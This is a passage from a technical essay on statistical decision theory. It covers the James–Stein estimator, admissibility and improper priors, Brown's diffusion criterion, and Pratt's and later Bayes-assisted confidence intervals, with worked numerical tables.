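For other values of θ, James and Stein show that (X − θ)·X/‖X‖² has an average of (p − 2)E(1/‖X‖²). The risk is then

p − [2b(p − 2) − b²] E(1/‖X‖²).

The bracket is positive for every b between 0 and 2(p − 2), so every such b gives an estimate that dominates X. With two means this range is empty. The table compares three estimates of ten means whose true values are all equal.

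| True value of all ten means | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risk of James–Stein | 2 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 9.75 |
| Risk of X/2 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 65 |

The estimate X/2 always shrinks X by the same factor, so its risk is high when the means are large. The James–Stein estimate shrinks less as ‖X‖² grows, so its risk never reaches 10. The same formula works for shrinking towards any fixed point, not only zero. Stein remarked that an admissible estimate of three or more means therefore involves an arbitrary choice.

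The James–Stein estimate is itself inadmissible. When ‖X‖² is below p − 2, the factor multiplying X is negative. For example, measurements of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give estimates of about −0.17 each. Replacing the factor with 0 whenever it is negative lowers the risk further.

Stein's result depends on measuring loss by the sum of squared errors across all the means. That sum can fall even when the estimate of one mean gets much worse. Suppose one mean out of 100 is 10 and the rest are 0. Then ‖X‖² is about 200, and the James–Stein estimate roughly halves every measurement. The total risk falls from 100 to about 50, but the expected squared error for the large mean rises from 1 to about 25. Someone who cares only about that mean has no reason to prefer the James–Stein estimate. Stein also suggested that little or no improvement may be possible if the loss is the largest single error instead of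 the sum of squares.

James and Stein show that X remains inadmissible even for losses that flatten out, such as smooth concave functions of the total squared error. This answers critics who suspected that the result came from the way squared error grows without limit. James and Stein also state a version that requires only finite fourth moments, not normal distributions.

### What this means for improper priors

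X is the generalized Bayes estimate under the flat prior for any number of means. A proper prior with positive weight everywhere would make its Bayes estimate admissible in this problem, but the flat prior gives no such guarantee. X has risk p at every θ, so its average risk under the flat prior is infinite. A rival can have a lower risk everywhere and still have an infinite average, so comparing the averages cannot show that X is admissible. Wald ran into this difficulty. James and Stein report that in 1939 he tried to prove that the natural estimate of a single location parameter is admissible, but exchanged the order of two integrals without checking that they converged.

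The flat prior also has implausible consequences. It favours no value of any single mean, but it strongly favours large values of ‖θ‖, because much more of the space lies far from zero than near it. With 100 means and ‖X‖² = 200, the posterior expectation of ‖θ‖² is 300, although the sampling argument suggests a value near 100.

Even so, the flat prior's 95% credible interval for any single mean, Xᵢ ± 1.96, has exactly 95% coverage however many other means there are. Whether the flat prior is a good one depends on what the statistician wants to use it for.

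### Brown's criterion

Some improper priors give admissible estimates, and in 1971 Lawrence Brown found a way to tell which ones. According to *A Review of Brown 1971 (in)admissibility results under scale mixtures* (2021), Brown's paper "nearly completely settles" the question for estimating normal means under squared error.

The criterion concerns a particle diffusing through p-dimensional space, which means that its motion combines continuous random movement with a drift. At each point x, the drift equals the estimate at x minus x itself, so an estimate that shrinks x towards zero pulls the particle towards zero. Subject to technical conditions, the generalized Bayes estimate is admissible if the particle is certain to keep returning to the region where it started, and inadmissible if it might never return.

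For X the drift is zero, and the particle follows ordinary Brownian motion. In one or two dimensions it always comes back (in two dimensions, to any small disc around its starting point), but in three or more it eventually leaves for good. X is likewise admissible in one or two dimensions and inadmissible in three or more. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, adds that Brown found a similar failure in three or more dimensions for a wide range of estimation problems.

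If the prior looks the same in every direction, m depends only on the distance r from zero, and the particle returns exactly when

∫₁^∞ dr / (rᵖ⁻¹ m(r))

is infinite. For the flat prior m is constant. The integral of 1/r is infinite, but only just, since it grows like a logarithm, and the integral of 1/r² is finite. Two dimensions are therefore a borderline case. Blyth's argument with normal priors fails there, because the weight of a bounded region and the largest possible gain both shrink like 1/τ². Stein needed a separate proof, which used a lower bound on the risk and also relied on the slow growth of a logarithm.

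The integral also shows how to repair the flat prior. If the prior density falls off like 1/‖θ‖ᵏ far from zero, the integral is infinite when k is at least p − 2. With three means, a density that falls off like 1/‖θ‖ is enough to make the estimate admissible, although the prior's total weight is still infinite.

Eaton proved a related result for more general problems in *Markov Chain Conditions for Admissibility in Estimation Problems with Quadratic Loss*. It replaces the diffusion with a random process that moves in discrete steps, and the estimate is admissible if that process keeps returning. Mathematicians are still working on the difficult cases. *Beyond Brown's radial tests* (2026) presents a prior for which neither of two tests by Brown can determine whether the estimate is admissible.

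### Proper priors that protect against the worst case

A statistician might want a proper prior and an estimate whose risk never exceeds that of X. Since X is minimax and has risk p everywhere, the estimate must be both proper Bayes and minimax. In 1971 William Strawderman constructed such estimates for five or more means. His 1972 paper *On the existence of proper Bayes minimax estimators of the mean* proved that none exist for four or fewer, as Brown had conjectured.

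Priors that fall off like 1/‖θ‖ᵏ help to explain why the threshold is p = 5. When the measurements are large, their Bayes estimates are close to (1 − k/‖X‖²)X, which is the James–Stein form with b = k. By the risk formula above, the risk exceeds p when θ is far from zero unless k is at most 2(p − 2). But the prior's total weight is finite only if k is greater than p. Some k meets both conditions only if p is greater than 4.

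| Number of means, p | Admissible if k is at least | Minimax only if k is at most | Proper if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

No value of k meets the last two conditions together when there are three or four means, but with five means, any k above 5 and up to 6 meets both. For six or more means, one of Strawderman's priors has λ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and, given λ, each mean normally distributed with mean 0 and variance (1 − λ)/λ. The density of this prior falls off with k = p + 2.

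*Proper Bayes Minimax Estimators of the Multivariate Normal Mean Vector* (Strawderman, 1973) extends the existence result for five or more means to measurements with an unknown common variance. *Constructing Bayes Minimax Estimators via Integral Transformations* (Fourdrinier, Strawderman and Wells, 2025) derives more estimates of this type.

With five or more means, some proper priors give Bayes estimates that dominate X. With three or four, every proper Bayes estimate does worse than X at some θ, and the admissible estimates that dominate X all come from improper priors. Requiring priors to be proper therefore increases worst-case risk, at least with three or four means.

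### Always saying 3

Admissibility can also be far too easy to achieve. With one normal measurement again, the procedure that ignores it and always reports 3 has risk (θ − 3)², which is 0 when θ = 3. Any procedure that dominated it would also need zero risk at θ = 3, so it would have to report 3 for almost every measurement possible under that mean. Normal distributions with different means can all produce the same measurements, so the dominating procedure would report 3 whatever the true mean and would be no better. Always reporting 3 is therefore admissible. It is also Bayes for the prior that puts all its probability on θ = 3.

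The same holds for always reporting 3 for each of ten means. If the means are all 0, this procedure's risk is 90, compared with 10 for X and 2 for the James–Stein estimate, but it is the only admissible one of the three. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* calls admissibility an "admittedly weak" criterion. Checking for it can reveal avoidable loss, as it did with X, but admissibility is little reason to use a procedure.

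### Infinitesimal prior weights

Limits and improper priors both extend the idea of a Bayes procedure, and both need technical conditions. Duanmu and Roy instead extended the numbers, using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals to the real numbers. An infinitesimal is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, and its reciprocal is infinite. A prior can then give a parameter value an infinitesimal weight, or spread its weight over an infinite distance, and still have a total weight of exactly 1.

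Their method applies Wald's hyperplane argument to a "hyperfinite" set. In nonstandard analysis, such a set can contain every ordinary parameter value and still obey the rules for finite sets. The argument therefore works on this set, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane again gives the prior.

Duanmu and Roy's first theorem is about extended admissibility, which means that no other procedure lowers the risk by some fixed amount at every θ. They prove that, among procedures with finite risk, a procedure is extended admissible if and only if, for some prior of the new kind, its Bayes risk is within an infinitesimal of the best that ordinary procedures achieve. This condition is weaker than admissibility. X satisfies it even with ten means, because the advantage of the James–Stein estimate shrinks toward zero as θ moves away from zero.

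In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and David Schrittesser closed this gap by proving that a procedure is admissible if and only if it is exactly Bayes among all ordinary procedures for a prior that gives every ordinary parameter value a positive weight, possibly an infinitesimal one. The proof that such a Bayes procedure is admissible works as in the finite case, because even an infinitesimal weight is positive.

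The theorem does not require compactness, continuity or a special form of loss. A single infinitesimal prior can also replace the sequence of priors in Blyth's method. For one normal mean, take a normal prior with an infinite standard deviation K. The Bayes risk of X is then within 1/(1 + K²) of the minimum, while any ordinary interval has prior probability of order 1/K, which is infinitely larger. Duanmu and Roy apply the same calculation to two means, but both quantities are then of order 1/K², so that case still depends on Stein's proof.

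The 2021 paper also applies the method to a practical problem, combining two samples to estimate a mean shared by populations with different unknown variances. The Graybill–Deal estimate weights each sample's average by the inverse of its estimated variance. Statisticians had not settled whether this estimate is admissible, and the paper proves that it is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimates.

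The theorem changes little for someone who has to choose a prior. It proves that a prior exists for any given admissible procedure, including one that always estimates 3 whatever the data. A suitable prior for that procedure puts all but an infinitesimal part of its weight on θ = 3, and someone who believed it would still be almost certain that θ = 3 after a measurement of 10. The prior for X is no easier to believe. It has an infinite standard deviation and gives only an infinitesimal probability to θ lying between minus a trillion and plus a trillion.

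## Pratt's intervals: guaranteed coverage with the shortest average length, 1961 onwards

An admissible estimator can do well at one value of θ and very badly elsewhere, as the one that always reports 3 does. A confidence procedure is more constrained, because its coverage must reach the stated level at every θ. Many procedures meet this condition, and some give shorter intervals than others. In 1961 the American statistician John Pratt showed how to find the one with the smallest expected length, averaged over a prior. Pratt's intervals are optimal under that prior, but they are not credible intervals, and a statistician can use them without believing the prior.

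### Expected length and false values

Let C(x) be the set that a procedure reports after data x. Its length is the integral, over all values t, of a function that equals 1 when t is in the set and 0 when it is not. Now average this length over the data that a true value θ could produce. Exchanging the average and the integral gives

E_θ[length of C(X)] = ∫ P_θ(C(X) contains t) dt.

The true value is a single point, so it adds nothing to the integral. Expected length is therefore the probability of covering a false value, integrated over all such values. J. K. Ghosh published the same result in 1961, and statisticians now call it the Ghosh–Pratt identity.

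For the single normal measurement with variance 1, the usual interval, X ± 1.96, covers a false value 83% of the time if that value is one unit from the truth, 48% if it is two units away and 15% if it is three. Integrating the coverage probability over all values on the line gives 3.92, the length of the interval.

The identity splits one problem about intervals into many separate problems about tests. For each t, let A(t) be the set of measurements for which the interval contains t. We can treat A(t) as the acceptance region of a test of the hypothesis that θ = t. Coverage at t is 95% if this test wrongly rejects t 5% of the time. Within that limit, the expected length at θ is smallest if each test rejects t as often as possible when the true value is θ. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already shown how to build such a "most powerful" test, which rejects t when the data are sufficiently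 more probable under θ than under t.

### A single guess

Suppose a statistician wants short intervals if θ is 0 and does not mind how long they are otherwise. The most powerful test of t = 2 against 0 rejects 2 when X is low, because 0 produces low measurements more often than 2 does. For the test to wrongly reject 2 only 5% of the time, the cutoff must be 2 − 1.645. The usual interval corresponds to a test that also rejects 2 when X is above 3.96, which uses half of the permitted 5% on measurements that 0 would almost never produce.

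Collecting the values that pass their tests gives an interval that runs

from the smaller of 0 and X − 1.645 to the larger of 0 and X + 1.645.

Pratt's interval always contains 0. After a measurement of 0 it is 3.29 units long, and after a measurement of 5 it runs from 0 to 6.64. If θ really is 0, its expected length is 3.33, which is 15% less than the standard interval's 3.92. No 95% confidence procedure has a lower expected length at 0, because each of the tests is the best possible, so even a perfect guess of θ can shorten the interval by only 15% on average.

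### Averaging over a prior

A statistician with a vaguer idea of θ can average the expected length over a prior π. Another exchange of integrals gives

∫ E_θ[length of C(X)] π(θ) dθ = ∫ P_m(X is in A(t)) dt,

where P_m is the probability when X has density m, the density of the data averaged over the prior. Statisticians call m the prior predictive distribution. The problem again separates into one test for each t. We need the region A(t) that has 95% probability when θ = t and as little probability as possible under m. The most powerful test of t against m rejects t when m(x)/f(x | t) is above a cut-off k(t), which we set so that the test is wrong 5% of the time. The optimal confidence set is therefore

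C(x) = all values t for which m(x)/f(x | t) ≤ k(t).

This argument works because length is a sum of separate contributions from each t, and squared length is not.

With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, m is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The test then accepts t when X is close enough to 2t, the measurement that would make t the posterior mean. For example, it accepts t = 1 when X is between −0.65 and 4.65, while the test behind the usual interval accepts it when X is between −0.96 and 2.96. Nearly all of the permitted 5% chance of rejecting a true t now comes from values of X below t, in the direction of the prior mean.

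The table compares expected lengths. All three procedures have at least 95% coverage at every θ.

| True value θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Pratt's interval for a single guess of 0 | 3.33 | 3.45 | 3.89 | 4.69 | 6.64 |
| Pratt's interval for a normal prior with variance 1 | 3.34 | 3.44 | 3.74 | 4.25 | 5.53 |

The expected length in the bottom row, averaged over the prior, is 3.44. Pratt worked out this case in 1963 and reported that the interval was 11% shorter than the usual one, though the reduction from the usual length of 3.92 is closer to 12%. Because interval length is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, Pratt equated this reduction with a 23% smaller sample.

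The saving falls quickly as the prior spreads out. When the prior standard deviation is four times that of the measurement, Pratt's interval is only 1.5% shorter on average, equivalent to saving 3% of the observations. But a wider prior gives more protection against a bad guess. With a prior standard deviation of 4, θ can be about 6 units from the prior mean before the usual interval becomes shorter. The limit is about 3.2 units with a standard deviation of 2, and about 2 when the prior is a single guess. As the prior standard deviation goes to infinity, Pratt's interval approaches X ± 1.96.

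### Confidence and posterior probability

Pratt also asked whether using a prior to choose the interval would make its confidence level agree with its posterior probability. For the prior with variance 1, the answer is mostly no:

| Measurement X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | −1.96 to 1.96 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 3.04 to 6.96 |
| Its posterior probability | 99% | 98% | 91% | 74% | 22% |
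| Pratt's interval | −1.64 to 1.64 | −0.66 to 2.64 | 0.02 to 3.64 | 0.43 to 4.64 | 1.12 to 6.64 |
| Its posterior probability | 98% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| 95% credible interval | −1.39 to 1.39 | −0.89 to 1.89 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 1.11 to 3.89 |

The posterior probability of Pratt's interval is much closer to 95% than that of the usual interval, especially after a surprising measurement. But Pratt still considered 95% a poor approximation, even for measurements that the prior makes likely. Calling Pratt's interval "95% probable" after X = 2 is wrong under the prior used to construct it.

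The reason is that the two kinds of interval select values differently. By Bayes's theorem, f(x | t)/m(x) equals the posterior density of t divided by its prior density. Pratt's set therefore contains the values whose density the data have raised by a large enough factor, while the usual credible set contains the values with the highest posterior density. After a measurement of 5, θ = 5 has a posterior density of only about 0.001, so the credible interval excludes it. But this is more than 700 times its prior density, so Pratt's interval includes it.

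### A weighting that nobody has to believe

Pratt remarked that we can read the weight function as a prior but do not have to. Coverage depends only on how often each test wrongly rejects its own t, and the weights do not affect that. A badly chosen prior therefore makes the intervals longer but does not change their coverage. In the earlier example, where the prior was too narrow, with a variance of 1 when the true values had a standard deviation of 3, the credible interval's success rate fell to about 62%. Pratt's interval still contains the true value 95% of the time, and its average length is about 4.13, 5% longer than the usual interval.

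In some problems the best weighting could not be anyone's honest opinion. Evans, Hansen and Stark (2005), in *Minimax expected measure confidence sets for restricted location parameters*, studied a normal mean that must lie within a known distance of zero, as happens with some physical quantities. They looked for the 95% confidence procedure with the smallest worst-case expected length. As in the minimax problems described earlier, the solution is optimal for a least favourable prior. If the known distance is at most 3.29, this prior puts all its weight on zero, so anyone who believed it would already be certain that θ is zero and would not need an interval. The solution is then Pratt's interval for a single guess of 0, cut off at the known limits. When the mean must lie between −3 and 3, the expected length of this interval is never more than about 3.3, which is 16% below the worst case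 for the usual interval cut off in the same way.

The statistician may even choose the prior for reasons unrelated to precision. *Confidence intervals*, a 2019 post on the statistician Thomas Lumley's blog, points out that an author could centre the prior on the value they want readers to accept. In a simulation with a true value of 0 and a prior centred on 1, 21 of 200 intervals at the 90% level missed the true value, about as many as expected, but all 21 lay above zero. To show how little coverage guarantees, the post also describes a trivial procedure that is a valid 95% confidence procedure for any quantity. The statistician rolls a twenty-sided die, reports nothing if it shows 20, and otherwise reports the whole real line.

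A reader of a single Pratt interval therefore needs to know how the statistician chose the weights. If the statistician picks the centre after seeing the measurement, the coverage guarantee is lost, because it depends on fixing each test before the data arrive.

Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, applied the same idea to predicting a new observation. Hoff describes the prior, at its most general, as "a weighting function that prioritizes regions of the parameter space". The method requires a statistic Z, calculated from the old and new observations together, that contains all their information about θ. Given Z, the distribution of the new observation no longer depends on θ. If a set has 95% probability under that distribution for every value of Z, it therefore has 95% coverage at every θ. The prior is used only to choose the set with the smallest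 average size.

Hoff's method also applies to conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. A conformal method scores each possible new value by how well it fits the observed values, and keeps the values whose scores are not unusually low. Hoff proved that the best score is the Bayesian posterior predictive density, which is the density of a new observation averaged over the posterior. The resulting set still differs from the Bayesian prediction set, which does not have the same coverage at every θ.

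### Taking the prior from other groups

Few people used Pratt's intervals for the next half-century. In *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, Yu and Hoff (2016) suggest that this was because Pratt assumed that the variance of the data was known and because the user had to supply a prior. They removed both obstacles and called the approach "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB.

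Yu and Hoff describe each procedure by how it divides the permitted 5% error between the two tails of each test. The usual interval always divides it equally. Any other division also gives exact 95% coverage, even one that varies with θ, and the prior determines which division minimizes the average length. This formulation also lets the method handle an unknown variance, with Student's t-distribution replacing the normal.

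For a prior variance of 1/4 and a measurement equal to the prior mean, Yu and Hoff report an interval length of 3.29, or 84% of the usual length. This is twice 1.645, the same as for a single guess. The interval is longer than usual when the measurement is far from the prior mean. At a distance of 5, it is about 6.3 units long, or 60% longer. The possible reduction in length is larger at lower confidence levels. A 50% interval at the prior mean is about a quarter as long as the usual one.

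Yu and Hoff obtain a prior in studies of many similar groups. For each group, they estimate the mean and spread of the group means from all the other groups, and use these estimates as the prior's mean and spread. The prior is random but independent of that group's own data, so coverage for the group stays at exactly 95%. This holds even if the group means are not normally distributed, as long as the measurements within the group are.

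They tested the method on radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. The usual interval was wider in 77 of the 82 counties with more than one home, and 30% wider on average. They then simulated 10,000 data sets, using the observed county averages and variances as the true values:

| 95% interval | Average width | Coverage in individual counties |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.28 | 95% |
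| FAB | 1.60 | 95% |
| Credible, with an estimated prior | 1.61 | about 91% to 98% |

The FAB intervals matched the credible intervals in width and kept their coverage in every county. The reduction in width is much larger than Pratt's 15% limit for a known variance. Small samples probably explain much of the difference. Moving all the permitted error to one tail lowers the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.645 for a normal distribution, but from 12.7 to 6.3 for a county with only two homes.

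Kabaila (2024), in *On Yu and Hoff’s confidence intervals for treatment means*, objected to judging the lengths by an average over a distribution of group means. Kabaila instead treated the means as fixed and divided the expected length of one group's interval by that of the usual interval. With five groups and a known variance, this ratio is 0.858 when all five means are equal, close to the lowest possible value of 0.85. It approaches 1 when the other four means are very spread out, because the estimated prior is then wide. But if the other four stay close together while the group's own mean moves away, the ratio grows without limit.

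This is a serious drawback because the groups with unusual means can be the ones that matter most to an investigator. Kabaila cites a 1952 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann to minimise average risk only among procedures whose worst-case risk stays below a chosen limit. A coverage requirement alone does not limit worst-case length in this way.

### Priors that limit the length

Kabaila suggests that the unlimited length comes from requiring the prior to be independent of the group's own data. Cortinovis and Caron (2024), in *Bayes-Assisted Confidence Regions*, instead attribute it to the thin tails of the normal prior. They prove that the interval for a normal mean with known variance always contains the posterior mean. At any confidence level above 50% it also contains the measurement X, so it is at least as long as the gap between the two. Under a normal prior with variance 1, the posterior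 mean is X/2, so the gap grows in proportion to X.

Under a prior with heavier tails, a very large measurement moves the posterior mean almost all the way to X. Cortinovis and Caron distinguish three cases:

| Prior | Posterior mean after a very large X | Length of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ever further below X | Grows without limit |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | A fixed distance below X | Levels off above the usual length |
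| Horseshoe (power-law tails) | Approaches X | Returns to the usual length |

For example, with a Laplace prior of scale 1, the 95% interval after a very large measurement runs from about X − 3.65 to X + 1.65, a length of 5.29, which is about 35% longer than the usual interval. The horseshoe prior has both a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, which suits problems where most effects are tiny and a few are large. Coverage is exact in all three cases. The fix works without giving up independence, which suggests that the normal prior is the main source of the problem Kabaila found.

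Cortinovis and Caron applied the method to measurements of 2,540 small RNA molecules from 4,113 people tested for breast cancer. They fitted a linear regression for cancer status and calculated 70% intervals for every coefficient, with priors centred on zero. The normal and Laplace priors gave shorter intervals than usual for about 93% of the coefficients, and the horseshoe prior for about 90%. But the intercept was far from zero, and its interval was about 48 times the usual width under the normal prior, about 1.5 times under the Laplace prior, and the usual width under the horseshoe prior. Coverage is only approximate here, because cancer status takes just two values and the researchers had to estimate the variance.

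A Bayesian would probably choose whichever of these priors best describes the likely effects. For a user of Pratt's method, the choice also depends on how much extra interval length they can tolerate when the guess is wrong.

### Intervals assisted by machine-learning predictions

Cortinovis and Caron (2025) later applied Pratt's method to prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *FAB-PPI*. PPI is for researchers who have a few cases with known answers and many more for which they have only a model's predictions. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction over the large set and correct it by the model's average error on the small set. Standard PPI uses an ordinary confidence interval for this correction. If the model is good, the correction should be close to zero, so Cortinovis and Caron used Pratt's method with a prior centred at zero.

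In one simulation, they had 200 cases with known answers and gave the model a bias of between −1.5 and 1.5. Their 90% intervals were shorter than those of standard PPI when the bias was small, but became longer as it grew. Under the normal prior the intervals kept growing, while under the horseshoe prior they eventually returned to the standard length.

Results on real data were similar. The new intervals were shorter than both PPI and classical intervals, with comparable coverage, for averages in data on protein structures, galaxies and forests, and for a logistic regression on healthcare data. On a genetic data set with heavily biased predictions, the horseshoe version matched PPI, but the normal version gave much wider intervals. For one coefficient in a regression on census data, both versions did worse than the alternatives when there were few known answers, and only the horseshoe version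 caught up as the number increased.

The coverage guarantee is weaker here than in Pratt's problem, because it relies on a large-sample approximation. The example still suits the method well, because the researchers have a good reason to want precision near zero and do not have to trust the model for the interval to be valid.

### What the coverage requirement costs a Bayesian

A Bayesian who believes the prior can reply that guaranteeing coverage itself makes the intervals longer. Cortinovis and Caron (2024) mention a weaker requirement of 95% coverage on average over the prior. In the normal example with prior variance 1, the shortest sets that satisfy it are the 95% credible intervals, which have length 2.77. Requiring 95% coverage at every θ raises the average length by 24%, to 3.44. The extra length protects against values of θ that the Bayesian considers very unlikely.

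We can compare the intervals using the loss from Rougier's example, which is length plus a penalty for missing θ. The penalty is again set at 12.1 to favour the 95% credible interval. The average loss over the prior is then 3.4 for the credible interval, 4.0 for Pratt's interval and 4.5 for the usual one. After a measurement of 5, the posterior expected loss is 5.8 for Pratt's interval and 3.4 for the credible interval. A Bayesian who reports Pratt's interval then accepts a higher expected loss because of how the procedure performs on data sets that did not occur.

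Since only the product of loss and prior matters, some loss function must make Pratt's interval the Bayesian choice under the same prior. The penalty for missing θ would have to be about 4.6 if θ is 0, 10 if it is 1, 49 if it is 2 and 390 if it is 3. This penalty rises roughly as fast as the prior density falls, so it cancels most of the prior's influence on which values the interval may miss. The loss function comes from the coverage requirement, and few people would otherwise have it.

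However, the quality of the Bayesian calculation depends on the prior. If θ is actually 3, the credible interval misses it 59% of the time. With the penalty of 12.1, its expected loss is then 9.9, compared with 4.9 for Pratt's interval.

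## Length, squared length and other criteria for intervals, 1976 to 2026

Pratt fixed the coverage of an interval at every θ and minimised its expected length. A statistician could instead require the interval to contain θ with the stated probability given each data set, or only on average. The statistician could also penalise squared length, or the distance by which the interval misses θ. Any of these choices can change which interval is best, even with the same model, prior and data.

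### Jaynes's three failure times

In 1976 the physicist Edwin Jaynes complained that textbooks called frequentist methods superior without working out the Bayesian solutions to the same problems. He solved six common problems both ways and concluded that the Bayesian solution was at least as good every time.

One of the six concerns devices that a chemical inhibitor protects until an unknown time θ. Jaynes's statement of the problem in *How long will my machine last?* gives failure times x after θ the density exp(θ − x). We can't see the inhibitor run out, so we have to estimate θ from the failures. Suppose three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours. No device can fail before θ, so θ is at most 12.

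Loredo (1992), in *The Promise of Bayesian Inference for Astrophysics*, applies the same mathematics to the start of a supernova's neutrino burst. Failures occur one hour after θ on average, so the average failure time minus 1, which is 13 here, is an unbiased estimate of θ. Loredo gives the shortest 90% confidence interval based on this estimate as 12.15 to 13.83, though the formula gives 12.17 to 13.85. Every value in both intervals is impossible.

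The procedure still has 90% coverage at every θ, but its coverage for a particular sample depends on the total number of hours by which the two later failures exceed the earliest. The interval contains θ about 97% of the time when this total is 2 hours, 77% of the time when it is 4, and never when it is above 5.5, as in Jaynes's data, where it is 6. Totals above 5.5 occur in only 2.7% of samples, and higher coverage on other samples makes up for them. Loredo calls this the problem of recognizable subclasses, because anyone can tell from the data that a sample belongs to the group with poor coverage.

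With a flat prior, the posterior density rises exponentially up to 12 and is zero beyond it. The shortest interval with 90% posterior probability runs from 11.23 to 12. It contains only possible values and is less than half as long as the confidence interval.

A frequentist can reply that the first interval used the wrong statistic. In this model the earliest failure is sufficient, meaning it contains all the sample's information about θ. It comes within 0.77 hours of θ in 90% of samples, so a 90% confidence interval runs from 0.77 hours before the earliest failure up to the failure itself. For Jaynes's data that is again 11.23 to 12. This interval has 90% coverage however far apart the failures are.

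Jaynes acknowledged that the two answers agree once the frequentist uses the earliest failure, but pointed out that statisticians had commonly thought confidence intervals did not need to be based on sufficient statistics. Loredo added that applying Bayes's theorem produces the right statistic automatically, while a frequentist has to look for it. This is a practical advantage, but a frequentist who compared expected lengths, as Pratt did, would also have rejected the first interval, because the second has the same coverage and is less than half as long. The example is therefore a much stronger argument against using coverage as the only criterion than against judging procedures by their long-run performance.

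Agreement between a confidence interval and a credible interval from a flat prior is not always a good sign either. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in a blog post about Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*. A study estimates that an exposure triples the odds of a disease, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.1 to 8.2. A flat prior gives a credible interval with the same limits, although in reality such ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2.

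### Requiring 95% after each data set, or only on average

In Jaynes's problem the posterior has the same shape after every sample, and the data change only its location. In other problems some data sets are more informative than others. Suppose the posterior is always normal but its standard deviation, s, depends on the data.

If the interval must have 95% posterior probability after every data set, minimising length and minimising squared length both give the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96s, because the shortest interval also has the smallest squared length.

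The two criteria disagree if the interval needs 95% probability only on average over the prior and the data. The probability can then be lower after some data sets if it is higher after others. To find the best intervals, we minimise the expected value of Rougier's loss after each data set, where the loss is the interval's length plus a penalty κ if it misses θ. We then adjust κ until the average probability is 95%.

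Suppose the loss is the interval's length, plus κ if the interval misses the true value. Extending the interval by a small amount ε adds ε to the length and reduces the probability of a miss by ε times the posterior density at that end. The extension is worthwhile if the density there is above 1/κ, so the best interval contains all values with a density above this cut-off, which is the same for every data set. With squared length, extending an interval of length L by ε adds about 2Lε to the loss, so the cut-off is 2L/κ, which is higher for longer intervals.

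The following table shows the best intervals when the penalties are set to give 95% at s = 1. This requires a κ of about 17.1 for length and 134 for squared length.

| Posterior standard deviation s | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising length: posterior probability | 98% | 95% | 88% | 70% | 0% (empty set) |
| Minimising length: length of interval | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
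| Minimising squared length: posterior probability | 99% | 95% | 82% | 50% | 21% |
| Minimising squared length: length of interval | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The overall average depends on how often each value of s occurs, so a statistician who wanted exactly 95% would have to adjust both penalties.

At s = 7 the posterior is so spread out that its density never exceeds 0.057. The cut-off for length is 0.058, so no value of θ qualifies and the best set is empty. Squared length never leads to an empty set, because the first small piece of an interval adds almost nothing to the penalty. But at s = 2 and s = 4 it gives an interval with a lower posterior probability than length does.

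In general, minimising average squared length instead of average length makes the lengths vary less from one data set to another. Under the same constraint, the procedure that minimises average squared length has a smaller average squared length and a larger average length than the procedure that minimises average length. Its length therefore has a smaller variance, because the variance is the average squared length minus the square of the average length.

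### The paradox of 1993

The empty set at s = 7 is an example of a problem that Casella, Hwang and Robert studied in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (1993). They considered Student's t, where the statistician must estimate the spread of the data as well as the mean. Their loss was a linear combination of an interval's length and an indicator of whether it contains θ. As the data become noisier, the Bayes procedure under this loss eventually reports an empty set or a single point. A reader who saw only the single point might think the data had determined θ exactly.

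Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, illustrate the paradox by comparing a single point with the correct 95% interval for a normal quantity. The point has no length but always misses. The interval's length grows in proportion to the standard deviation s, while the penalty for missing stays the same, so the point scores better once s is large enough. With the penalty of 17.1 from the table, this happens when s is above about 4.15.

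Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, trace the paradox to a loss that combines an unbounded length term with a bounded penalty for a miss. To keep the posterior probability at 95% for every s, the penalty would have to be 17.1 times s, or about 120 at s = 7. But a loss function depends only on the true θ and the reported interval, so its penalty cannot rise just because a sample was uninformative.

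Casella and colleagues proposed limiting the penalty for length as well. One suggestion was to replace length L with L/(L + λ), which is always below 1. With λ at about 7.1, the best interval in the normal example again has 95% posterior probability at s = 1. At s = 0.5, 2, 4 and 7, the probabilities are 97%, 94%, 96% and 97%. The interval at s = 7 is about 31 units long, so the paradox no longer occurs.

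However, the result is only close to 95%, and the analyst still has to choose λ. Askanazi and colleagues point out that the value of λ that gives exactly 95% depends on the distribution, which may change from one forecast to the next. Rice and colleagues report that statisticians have not generally adopted these losses. They also object to any fixed penalty for a miss, because in scientific work an interval that just misses θ is usually more useful than one far from it.

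Combining length and coverage is difficult because they are separate goals. Casella and Hwang (1991) observed in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions* that no single well-defined loss function represents both. A statistician can avoid the problem by fixing the coverage in advance and letting the loss depend on length alone.

### Squared length with guaranteed coverage

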